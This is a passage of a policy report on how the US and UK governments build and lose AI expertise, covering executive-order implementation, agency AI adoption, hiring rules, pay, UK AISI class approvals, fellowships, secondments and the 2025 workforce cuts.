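Alliances between departments are harder to study. An executive at the software industry group BSA told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the order's most significant effect was perhaps to make the whole government examine AI at the same time. The chief AI officers also had a council where they could compare experiences. But one person interviewed by Wang and colleagues thought the council knew too little about AI, and the researchers found no similar forum for the staff who did most of the work.

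Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from internal advocacy. Once they know what gets approved, they may stop proposing anything else, and a leader who dislikes bad news will then hear less of it. The evidence on this kind of learning is mostly anecdotal and doesn't show whether its benefits or its harms are larger.

### What implementation reveals

Putting a policy into practice shows officials where its design was wrong, and they can correct the next one. US executive orders on AI are a fairly good example. A 2019 order required 40 agencies to publish AI plans, but only five did. Researchers at Stanford University documented this and other failures in 2022. The 2023 order set out tasks, responsible officials and deadlines much more clearly, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, thought the administration had learned from the earlier failures.

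Compliance had improved by October 2024. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies, and 55 of all 86, had by then published a plan or declared that they didn't use AI. The second figure is probably the fairer comparison with 2019, because large agencies have more staff for such work. GAO examined 13 of the order's management and hiring tasks and judged them all complete. But of the 69 tasks due within 180 days that the White House had declared finished, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm only 49 from public evidence. The other 20 may have been finished too, but outsiders couldn't learn from them.

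Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) mentions varied work, including competitions to build data tools for veterans' health care, a report on AI in criminal justice and guidance to help federal contractors avoid discrimination. Most of these counts measure whether a document appeared, not how much people learned from writing it, which can vary widely. Wang and colleagues' interviews pointed to a risk of "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper but neglect their purpose.

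Implementation can also expose an error that nobody corrects. Pahlka tells of a team that couldn't finish the software for new GPS satellites because one component kept breaking it. A 1996 law had required only general guidance on making systems work together, and the guidance had used the component as an example. Cautious officials at each lower level made it more binding, until everyone believed that Congress required it. The engineers knew the component was at fault, but nobody with the authority to drop it knew that it was optional, so it stayed. The project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

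### Buying AI and using it

Pahlka traces the shortage of digital skills in government to a mistake she dates mainly to the 1990s. Leaders of both parties saw digital technology as a set of tools to buy, so the government became expert in purchasing but hired too few people who understood what it was buying. She considers this far more dangerous with AI, because a system's performance can change after purchase. A medical model that works in one hospital may fail in another, so someone has to keep testing it.

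Pahlka's remedy is to move software from a project model to a product model. In the project model, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and most of the team then leaves. In the product model, a small permanent team, usually working alongside contractors, releases early versions and keeps improving them. Pahlka argues that this costs less in the long run, but the graphs she gave the Senate were fictional illustrations, so her testimony is weak evidence on cost. Her point that a departing team takes what it learned with it doesn't depend on the graphs.

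She also thinks the government mostly needs people who can use AI models, who cost less to hire than people who can train them. That is plausible for handling benefit claims and tax letters, but less convincing for a body like UK AISI, whose staff have to find dangers that a model's own developer missed.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the best recent picture of how US agencies use AI. It combines agencies' lists of AI uses from 2023 to 2025 with federal job advertisements, official memos, public comments and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Agencies compile the lists themselves, and some included ordinary statistical software. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report.

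| Agency size (employees) | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all uses in each of the three years. Absorptive capacity would predict this, since agencies that already know something about AI find it easier to learn more. Brookings also points to differences in agencies' missions and budgets, and the data can't separate these causes.

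Of more than 56,000 technical federal job listings since 2016, just over 1,600, or just under 3%, mentioned AI skills. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, during the government's AI Talent Surge. The number of AI listings then fell as hiring declined. These figures somewhat undercount expertise, because an agency can hire a data scientist who knows AI without mentioning AI in the listing.

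Staff learn more from a system they build than from one they buy. Contractors had worked on 72% of the projects in operation, while in-house work and contracting were about equally common among projects not yet in operation. Agencies may be relying more on their own staff for newer projects, or they may be able to build a prototype but not a finished system. More than half of the 2025 entries lack information on who developed the system, so it is hard to know which explanation is right.

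The 2023 order discouraged broad bans on generative AI so that staff could experiment with it on low-risk tasks. Agencies set different rules. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside services to protect personal data, while the State Department allowed their use but required a person to review every output. The State Department's staff probably learned more about how these systems fail. But Cohen and Levinthal warn that learning by doing mainly makes an organisation better at what it already does. An official who spends a year summarising letters with a chatbot will learn how well it does that task, but not whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

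### What survived the repeal

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another, published in the Federal Register (2025), that told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Much of the system for managing the government's own use of AI remained. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the old and new instructions from the White House budget office and finds more continuity than change. The US AI Safety Institute also remained after the order was revoked, because it was based on powers the Commerce Department already had, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains.

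| Work under the 2023 order | State by late 2024 | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named one | Kept, along with their council |
| Lists of AI uses | Annual, with new questions about risk | Kept; a 2022 law also requires them |
| Safeguards for sensitive uses | Deadline of December 2024 | Kept for "high-impact" uses, with a deadline of April 2026 |
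| Reports from developers of the largest models | Commerce had proposed a permanent rule | Order 14409 set up voluntary access to models instead |

The new president wanted agencies to use more AI, and the officers, lists and safeguards served that aim. The compulsory reports, which companies had to make, did not have this support. Officials could therefore still use what they knew about managing the government's own AI, but had less immediate use for what they knew about overseeing developers. Their knowledge of oversight became useful again in June 2026, when Order 14409 gave agencies several tasks similar to those in the repealed order.

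### Training existing staff

Most of the officials who will handle AI in the next few years already work in government. The 2023 order required every agency to offer AI training to employees, managers and leaders, including those in law, policy and purchasing. Wang and colleagues read the plans of 42 agencies and found that 37 intended to train their own staff. The Treasury designed separate courses for general users, technical experts, purchasing teams and leaders. Many smaller agencies relied on shared courses, such as those of the General Services Administration.

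Those are plans, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Brookings measured what staff learned. Brookings calls the shared courses valuable but says busy employees have little incentive to take them. It recommends counting AI skills in annual performance reviews. That would raise attendance, which is a poor measure of expertise. Cohen and Levinthal stress that brief exposure isn't enough. In research they cite, learners who stopped practising one type of problem before mastering it carried little over to the next.

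A useful evaluation would test a decision the training is meant to improve. For example, purchasing officials could read a vendor's proposal that gives an accuracy figure calculated on the system's own training data. If officials who had taken the course spotted the flaw more often than those on the waiting list, and still did so six months later, the course would have built some expertise. Short courses may be worth running even if most people fail such a test, because a little background makes it easier to learn from specialists later.

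### How governments lose what they learned

Turnover is the most visible cause. At least a quarter of the AI job listings in the Brookings data date from 2024 or later. Federal employees are easier to dismiss while on probation, which can last up to three years depending on the agency, so the newest AI specialists were among the easiest to dismiss when the administration cut the workforce in early 2025. Nobody has published how many left. The government also closed 18F, an in-house technology team, and staff left the US Digital Service, another in-house team.

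Agencies also lose knowledge through outsourcing, though less noticeably. When a contractor builds and runs a system, its employees learn why the system fails, while the agency's staff mostly learn to manage the contract. Pahlka adds that agencies sometimes nominally own their data but face technical barriers or extra fees when they try to get it from a vendor. Without the data, they can't check the system or easily hire anyone else to do so.

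Reorganisation breaks up records as well as teams. The government's AI website once listed each agency's chief AI officer, plans and uses of AI, but Brookings found that it now carries mostly speeches, orders and fact sheets. Many entries in the lists of AI uses have no permanent reference number. Brookings could match only about half of the 2024 entries to 2025 entries by agency and name. The other projects may have ended, failed or been renamed, and an official planning a similar one can't easily find out which.

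Chief AI officers are supposed to bring some of this knowledge together, but 71 of the 80 whom Wang and colleagues identified had another senior job, often running the agency's information technology. Some said the arrangement suited small agencies, which had too little AI work for a full-time post. In larger agencies, the second job left officers less time for AI.

In the extreme case, an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer recognises the developments that should persuade it to start again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". Permanent staff are the main protection against it. Brookings recommends pairing fixed-term specialists with career technologists, who keep the knowledge and working relationships when the specialists leave.

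## What stops governments from hiring AI specialists, and which rule changes help?

Agencies that want to pair fixed-term specialists with career technologists struggle to recruit them. People who can test a frontier model are scarce everywhere, and governments pay much less than AI companies, take months to hire, and often fail to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones when screening. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have both loosened their hiring rules, in different ways.

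### Pay

The General Schedule, which sets pay for most US federal staff below executive level, had a maximum salary of $195,200 in 2025. The America First Policy Institute contrasts this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The AI company figure comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees, and it probably includes shares that could lose value. Even so, the gap is too wide for governments to overcome through better job advertising.

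Agencies can pay a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's HR agency. For an engineer at the top of the scale, a 50% bonus would bring total pay to $292,800, but a separate limit caps it at $250,600. The engineer would still earn at most about half the company median. OPM can lift the limit for particular posts through "critical position pay", and the America First Policy Institute suggests using this for some AI roles.

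Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. For someone who joined an AI company early, selling could cost more than several years of lost salary. The rule is hard to relax because an official who owns part of a company shouldn't judge whether its model is safe.

### Months of processing

MeriTalk reports that US agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with a target of 80. The average had risen by about four days since 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

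AI specialists expect to be hired much faster. In their field, people normally start work one week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the UK civil service. A week seems short for anyone who has to give notice to a current employer, but a candidate with two offers is unlikely to wait three months for the lower-paid job.

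The Federation of American Scientists (2024) divides the average US government hiring time into 55 days from the manager's request to an accepted offer and another 46 days until the recruit starts. Even if a reform eliminated the first stage, hiring would still take more than six weeks.

These averages are approximate. Newhouse (2026), in *The watchdog gets watched*, reports that even GAO, which audits other agencies, left some data out of its own hiring times and used inconsistent start dates for the process.

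### Job categories and screening

The US government assigns each job to an occupation and a grade, which together largely determine its pay. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) criticizes this system as a product of the 1940s that suited non-technical clerical work. The system has no obvious occupation for someone who tests AI models by trying to make them misbehave. An agency has to advertise for a "computer scientist" or an "information technology specialist", and the second title will mostly attract people who run networks.

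Screening then removes some qualified applicants. The Federation of American Scientists found that 90% of competitive job announcements open to the public relied only on a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé review by HR staff. Because applicants who call themselves experts at everything do well on the questionnaire, a careful researcher who admits to limited experience with one method may never reach the hiring manager. Federal News Network reports that OPM has warned of "applicant inflation" in these questionnaires.

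In 2024, 26% of federal hiring managers didn't know about the hiring flexibilities already available to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Nationality, vetting and legal preferences

The UK AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for its other roles must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

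Security vetting can also make it harder to hire specialists from abroad. A Counter Terrorist Check or the next level, Security Clearance, usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten. Many of the institute's technical appointments last exactly two years, so a researcher who moves from Toronto to London for one could spend nearly all of it ineligible for clearance. Not every role needs vetting, and the researcher could still run tests on a model, but might not be allowed to read the intelligence on who would misuse it.

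US agencies must check that recruits meet any citizenship requirement, which can rule out the many foreign nationals who work at American AI companies. They must also request a background investigation. The Partnership for Public Service wants Congress to shorten the long waits for security clearance.

US law also gives military veterans preference in ordinary competitions, as a reward for their service. This needn't hurt an agency's hiring much if the assessment is good. But if the assessment is a self-rated questionnaire and forty applicants give themselves top marks, veterans' preference may decide which of them the manager sees. Britain's equivalents are milder. UK AISI takes part in schemes that offer interviews to disabled applicants and to civil servants facing redundancy, provided they meet the job's minimum requirements.

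### Britain's class approvals

British law requires the civil service to select people on merit through fair and open competition. Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them, or if they allow the service to take part in a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills.

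Departments can make most temporary appointments themselves, for up to two years. They need the commission's permission for a longer term, or for a salary at or above the minimum of the senior civil service's second pay band. Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives that minimum as £97,000. The department has to explain why existing staff can't do the job or why an open competition wouldn't work, and the commission can agree, add conditions or refuse.

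On UK AISI's current pay scale, engineers at the top three of its five levels earn more than £97,000, so each would need a separate case. In 2024 the commission and the institute began to pilot "class approvals", which replace those separate cases with one:

1. The department makes a case for a type of role before it knows who will fill it.
2. The commission sets conditions on the roles and on how the institute assesses candidates.
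3. The institute recruits within those conditions, using several technical and behavioural interviews, without asking again about each person.
4. The department reports each appointee to the commission, which publishes the names of those at or above the pay threshold.

The commission allowed the department to make more exceptions as the institute's processes and reporting improved. It also offers "bulk approvals", which cover a group of people the department has already named.

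The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 UK AISI staff for roughly the middle six months of 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers, all on 24-month appointments. The number may be higher, because the list omits names withheld for confidentiality. The list also includes lawyers on loan to the competition regulator, academics advising the Foreign Office and an adviser on school improvement. The commission says it has extended the class-approval approach to other organisations, but the list doesn't separate class approvals from bulk ones.

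A class approval removes the need for open competition and for separate permission for each person. Background checks and the Civil Service Code, which requires impartiality and honesty, still apply. The two-year limit also applies unless the commission agrees to an extension. The limit protects against abuse, but it also takes away the job security that Gailmard and Patty consider necessary for officials to invest in learning the job.

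### The technical allowance

Class approvals address a procedural problem but don't raise pay. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises pay by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary base salary, and its *Expression of Interest* advertisement lists the full pay scale. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
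|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

An engineer who starts at the bottom of level 5 has a base salary of £61,620. The allowance adds £43,380, or 70%, for a total of £105,000. The engineer receives it in monthly pay and can spend it on anything. The government calculates its pension contribution on the base salary alone, so it contributes £17,851 instead of the £30,419 it would contribute on the full £105,000. The allowance therefore costs the government less than an equal rise in base salary, and is worth less to the engineer.

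The 70% figure probably overstates the allowance's effect. The role is outside the pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, and an engineer within that framework might also earn more than the base salary.

At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $188,500, less than the top of the US General Schedule. The comparison is imperfect because British technology salaries are generally lower. But the institute has recruited specialists at these salaries, which suggests that a government doesn't have to match Silicon Valley pay if it can hire quickly and offer work that people can't do elsewhere.

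### US hiring authorities and shared lists

The main way to speed up hiring in the US is direct-hire authority, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can grant where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. In December 2023, OPM granted it until the end of 2028 for AI jobs from grade 9 to grade 15, the top of the General Schedule. The authority is still in force, although Executive Order 14110, which it was meant to support, is not. Under OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* guidance, an agency advertises the job publicly and can then appoint any qualified applicant without ranking candidates, applying veterans' preference or following the "rule of three", which traditionally limited managers to the three highest-ranked candidates.

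Excepted appointments avoid more of the process because they fall outside the competitive service. Under Schedule A and Schedule B, OPM can exempt particular agencies or types of job. In an emergency, an agency can use Schedule A to appoint anyone able to do the work, for up to 60 days. The Pentagon can also hire a limited number of "Highly Qualified Experts" and pay them outside the normal range. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to consider a similar programme that would let agency heads or chief AI officers each hire up to 20 AI experts. This would ease the problems with both pay and hiring procedures.

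Skills-based assessment keeps hiring competitive but tests applicants better. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 requires agencies to assess technical skills instead of relying on applicants' descriptions of themselves. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self Reported Assessments* forbids agencies, with narrow exceptions, from ranking applicants by self-assessment, even for direct hires. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) set a target for the 2027 financial year that every external recruit go through a validated assessment, such as a work sample or a technical evaluation led by experts.

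Technical tests are difficult for the agencies that most need help, because an agency with no AI engineers can't write or mark them well. The Partnership for Public Service adds that agencies lack money for such tests.

Shared lists of candidates, which US officials call "shared certificates", are a partial solution for small agencies that can't test data scientists themselves. Under a 2016 law, one agency can advertise a type of job, assess the applicants and share a list of qualified candidates with other agencies, which can then hire from it. By spring 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had circulated three lists with 717 candidates for the US Tech Force, a two-year programme for technologists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. OPM had already assessed these candidates.

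| Route | What it lets an agency avoid | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Ranking, veterans' preference, the rule of three | Public notice, skills assessment, citizenship and background checks, usual pay limits, one-year probation |
| Schedule A and Schedule B | Most competitive hiring procedures | Background checks and, usually, the ordinary pay scale |
| Highly Qualified Experts | Ordinary hiring rules and pay ranges | A limit on numbers; available only to the Pentagon |
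| Skills-based assessment | Reliance on self-rated questionnaires | Competition, veterans' preference, pay limits |
| Shared lists | A new advertisement and assessment by each agency | Each agency's own offer, checks and pay limits |

### Results so far

The effect of these rule changes on hiring speed is mostly unknown. The average US federal hire took 101.2 days in the 2023 financial year and 101 in 2024, when agencies first had direct-hire authority for AI jobs. This is weak evidence either way, because AI specialists are a tiny share of federal recruits. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of hiring times for AI posts filled by direct hire and similar posts filled by competition. The Civil Service Commission calls its pilot with UK AISI successful, but doesn't say how long the institute took to hire before or after it.

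Early experience with shared lists suggests that the delay has moved to a later stage of hiring. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told FedScoop that HR staff take time to make an offer after an agency has chosen someone. By August 2026 the Tech Force had hired about 300 people towards a goal of 1,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). Months earlier, agencies had received more than twice as many vetted names as the number hired, though they may have had good reasons to pass over some candidates.

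The British allowance has a visible effect on pay, while direct hire, skills tests and shared lists do not change American salaries. The America First Policy Institute concludes that direct-hire authority makes it easier to select AI specialists, but that attracting suitable ones is the harder task.

Faster hiring also helps only if the agency has permission to hire. Since late 2025, each US agency has needed a committee that includes its deputy head to approve every new or refilled vacancy, ExecutiveGov reports. Until its 2026 staffing plan was approved, an agency could hire only one person for every four who left, with exemptions for fields such as national security. Nextgov/FCW counted more than 19,500 technology employees who left the federal government in 2025, 65 times the number the Tech Force had hired by the following August. OPM, which runs the shared lists and helps agencies design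 tests, lost 35% of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps*.

For the US, then, the evidence can't separate a weak reform from a good reform that arrived during a hiring freeze and mass departures.

### The case for open competition

Governments adopted open competition to stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, US federal jobs went largely to people with the right party affiliation or connections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Open competition also gives applicants without connections a chance, which matters in AI safety, a small field where many candidates and interviewers already know each other.

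Patronage is still a worry. Shortly after Britain's 2024 election, departments used exceptions to appoint several people with links to the winning Labour Party. The Civil Service Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. It was "largely satisfied" with their processes and found fewer such appointments than in previous years, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024).

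A wider audit was less reassuring. Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reports 234 breaches of the recruitment rules in 2024–25, up from 71 the year before. The commission attributed the rise to the audit, which caught breaches that departments hadn't reported. Common breaches included making highly paid exceptional appointments without asking the commission first.

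UK AISI's class approvals include safeguards that address much of the concern about patronage. Several interviewers assess each candidate's technical skill, the term is limited, and senior appointees' names are public. A better candidate may never have heard about the job, which publishing names wouldn't reveal, but the institute reduces this risk by advertising technical roles on its website.

A formal competition does not guarantee neutral hiring. The Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 told agencies to ask applicants for most jobs how they would advance the president's executive orders. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* allows agency leaders or people they designate to help rank and select candidates. Requiring every candidate to pass a coding test, marked by engineers who don't know the candidates' identities, would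 probably do more to prevent patronage than a longer list of applicants.

Equal pay is harder to reconcile with the new rules. At UK AISI, a policy official with the same £61,620 base salary as the level 5 engineer would earn at least £43,380 less. The official may get the engineer's test result to a minister in time, so it isn't obvious that the engineer's work is worth 70% more to the government. The institute has to justify the gap on the grounds that AI companies compete far more for the engineer than for the official. Tying the allowance to technical roles and publishing the scale at least prevents managers from negotiating a private deal with each recruit, but the official could still reasonably ask for an allowance too.

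## Do fellowships, secondments and fixed-term jobs work?

Governments can avoid some of these hiring problems by taking people on for a limited time. An engineer who would not join the civil service permanently may agree to spend a year there, and sometimes another organisation pays the salary. These routes bring technical people into government, and some stay, but there is much less evidence that they change what governments decide about AI.

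The main US routes differ in who chooses the person, who pays and how long the person stays.

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Whom the person answers to | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | TechCongress, which then helps the fellow choose an office | TechCongress | A senior staffer in a congressional office | Ten months |
| Horizon Fellowship | Horizon, which then helps match the fellow with a host | Horizon | The host agency, congressional office or think tank | One to two years |
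| Presidential Innovation Fellows | General Services Administration | Federal government | Leaders of the host agency | One year |
| US Digital Corps | General Services Administration | Federal government | The host agency | Two years, then possibly a permanent job |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, by agreement with the lender | Agency, lender or both | The agency | Up to two years, extendable to four |
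| US Tech Force | The federal personnel office vets; agencies choose | Federal government | The agency | Two years |

### Fellowships with outside funding

TechCongress is a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes a programme for people with two to six years' experience, who work from January to October for $6,500 a month. Fellows do much the same work as other congressional staff, such as drafting bills, preparing hearings and explaining technology to members. The 2026 cohort has 15 fellows, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

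The Horizon Fellowship focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs it, gives fellows ten weeks of part-time training and then pays them from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. In an early 2026 job advertisement, Horizon reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows to come that year. Some fellows work at think tanks, so these totals overstate how many people Horizon has put into government.

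The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs an older and broader fellowship for scientists and engineers, usually lasting a year. Host offices help choose the fellows. AAAS's *We are making impact* includes advice for finalists on handling a week of interviews with the offices they hope to join. The hosts listed in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* include Congress, the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US testing centre.

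A congressional office that takes a TechCongress or Horizon fellow gets a specialist without paying a salary. The arrangement also gives outside funders some influence over which specialists are available.

### Government programmes

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings, purchasing and technology to other agencies, runs two fellowships. One, Presidential Innovation Fellows, brings in established technologists to advise senior officials. Its 2026 class has 17 fellows at ten agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*.

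The US Digital Corps recruits people at the start of their careers. Fellows begin at grade 9 of the General Schedule and receive a recruitment incentive worth half their starting salary, which brings first-year pay in Washington to more than $86,000. Those who finish successfully can move into a permanent post. The first cohort, in 2022, had 38 people. MeriTalk's *GSA Celebrates Largest Graduating Class of U.S. Digital Corps Fellows* reports that in July 2026 the programme celebrated its largest graduating class, 71 fellows from 15 agencies.

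### Secondments

A secondee works for the government while remaining employed elsewhere. The main US law on secondments, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, including how well these secondments would work.

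The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the agency can pay the whole salary, part of it or nothing, and a charitable foundation can cover the lender's costs. Secondees must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. They can lead a project but can't supervise federal employees, for example by writing their annual ratings. Either side can end the arrangement at any time.

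The Act excludes companies, and therefore most of the people who build frontier models. Arranging a secondment under it usually takes three to six months and can take a year, partly because lawyers on both sides have to agree the terms. Still, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), by the White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force, called these secondments "excellent, but underutilized".

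Britain's nearest equivalents are secondments and the two-year appointments that UK AISI relies on. The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", mostly from member states' governments, usually for no more than four years. Their home employer keeps paying their salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. These experts already know how governments work, but few will have trained a frontier model.

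### How many people stay?

Most of the published figures come from the programmes themselves, and they measure different things.

| Programme | Reported result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Digital Corps, 2022 cohort | 95% of graduates planned to stay in the civil service | The programme |
| TechCongress | 35 of 130 fellows became full-time congressional staff | The programme |
| TechCongress | Over two-thirds stayed in the public sector | The programme |
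| Horizon Fellowship | All who finished stayed in policy or public service | A charity that advises donors |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2012–2019 | 20% worked in government two jobs later | An outside researcher |

The Digital Corps figure, from GSA (2024), covers about 35 people on the day they graduated. It is unsurprisingly high, since the programme is designed to end in a permanent job. Outcomes were more mixed for the 2026 graduates, with some staying and others leaving for companies, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026), which doesn't give the proportions.

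TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives the count of 35, which is 27% of the fellows placed. The two-thirds figure TechCongress uses in recruiting can also be true, because it covers the whole public sector. The 27% figure is more useful to someone who cares mainly about Congress.

Horizon's perfect record appears in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge evaluation that recommends the institute to donors. "Policy and public service" is a broad category. The evaluation also relies on interviews with fellows and others in the policy world, which can't show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Founders Pledge considers it too early to judge the effect on careers.

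To find that effect, researchers need to know what similar people did without a fellowship. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, compared fellows with finalists who never became fellows. They used public career profiles to follow 2,141 people from four US programmes for up to nine years after they applied. They calculated how much the share of fellows in government jobs had changed since before the application, and subtracted the change among finalists. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as a stronger interest in government from the start, but not of a difference that appears later. For example, selectors may have been good at spotting people who were about to commit to public service.

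In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job than finalists who weren't selected. The gap narrowed over time but was still there eight years after the programme began. This is the best evidence that fellowships bring in people whom government would otherwise lose. But 57% of those finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards, so not every fellow who stays does so because of the programme.

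If the 30-point effect held for TechCongress, it would take about 3.3 fellowships to put one more person in a government job the following year. Each ten-month stipend cost $65,000, so the stipends would total about $217,000. That leaves out the programme's overheads and the value of the work all the fellows did in Congress.

None of the four programmes specialised in AI, so the effect for AI specialists could be larger or smaller. Their better-paid alternatives make them more likely to leave government after a programme, but also make rejected finalists less likely to enter government at all, which would widen the gap between accepted and rejected finalists.

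A study of technology fellowships, which are closer to AI, was less encouraging. Sarah Schacht traced 438 former fellows of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, Code for America and Fuse Corps. Only 76 (17%) were working in government two jobs after the fellowship, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. About 20% had become vendors to government within two years. Schacht relied on LinkedIn, public résumés and fellows' own reports, and a surprising number of fellows couldn't be found online, so 17% may be too low.

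This 17% isn't directly comparable with the Digital Corps' 95%, because it describes people two jobs later, while the 95% describes fellows' plans at graduation. Still, the design of the programmes probably explains part of the difference. Schacht suggests that people treat a "tour of duty" as a career break, and that fellows who want to stay start looking too late, because a government job search should begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. A TechCongress fellow who followed that advice would have to start looking between the end of February and the end of April, after two to four months in the job, whereas a Digital Corps fellow already has a route to a permanent post.

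### The AI Talent Surge

Biden's 2023 executive order began the AI Talent Surge, a campaign to recruit AI specialists across the US government. In the two weeks after the order, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles. The two programmes expected to fill 114 places of all kinds in 2024.

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force counted at least 172 people hired between 30 October 2023 and 31 March 2024. Agencies recruited at least 150 of them through their own hiring. Another 21 were Presidential Innovation Fellows, and one joined the US Digital Service. Fellowships played a small part in these first five months, though the Digital Corps planned to add 52 people that summer. Agencies intended to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and said that meeting their current needs would take a further 350. The Defense Department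 had separate and much larger plans.

These totals need some care because agencies supplied their own numbers and the task force counted "AI-enabling" roles, which include lawyers, programme managers and recruiters. Such people can be very useful to an AI team, but not all of the 172 hires could necessarily test a model.

Some of the recruits probably lacked the tools for their jobs. The task force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI. About half also said there was no clear process for requesting these resources. Delays would matter more to a one-year fellow than to a permanent employee, because a six-month wait for computing power would take up half the fellowship.

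### The 2025 cuts

The Trump administration reversed much of this growth within weeks of taking office. In February 2025 it dismissed probationary and short-term workers, including Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to a WIRED report cited by FedScoop. It also closed 18F and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since the inauguration, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. That figure is lower than the 19,500 technology departures counted for 2025 alone, presumably because it uses a narrower definition.

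The government also lost scientific expertise. *The Unraveling of Public Science*, from the Partnership for Public Service, counts 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. OPM classifies most of these departures as voluntary. The Partnership thinks the administration's actions played a large role, because many people feared dismissal or accepted payments to leave.

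The Digital Corps seems to have survived the cuts fairly well. The task force had expected it to take on 80 fellows in 2024, and 71 fellows graduated in July 2026, around when a cohort that started in 2024 would have finished. If they were the same cohort, most of its members completed the fellowship despite the cuts. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program shrank more, from 34 planned hires in 2024 to a class of 17 in 2026.

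### US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, points out that the Biden administration had already used the same methods, such as job lists shared between agencies and special programmes for technologists.

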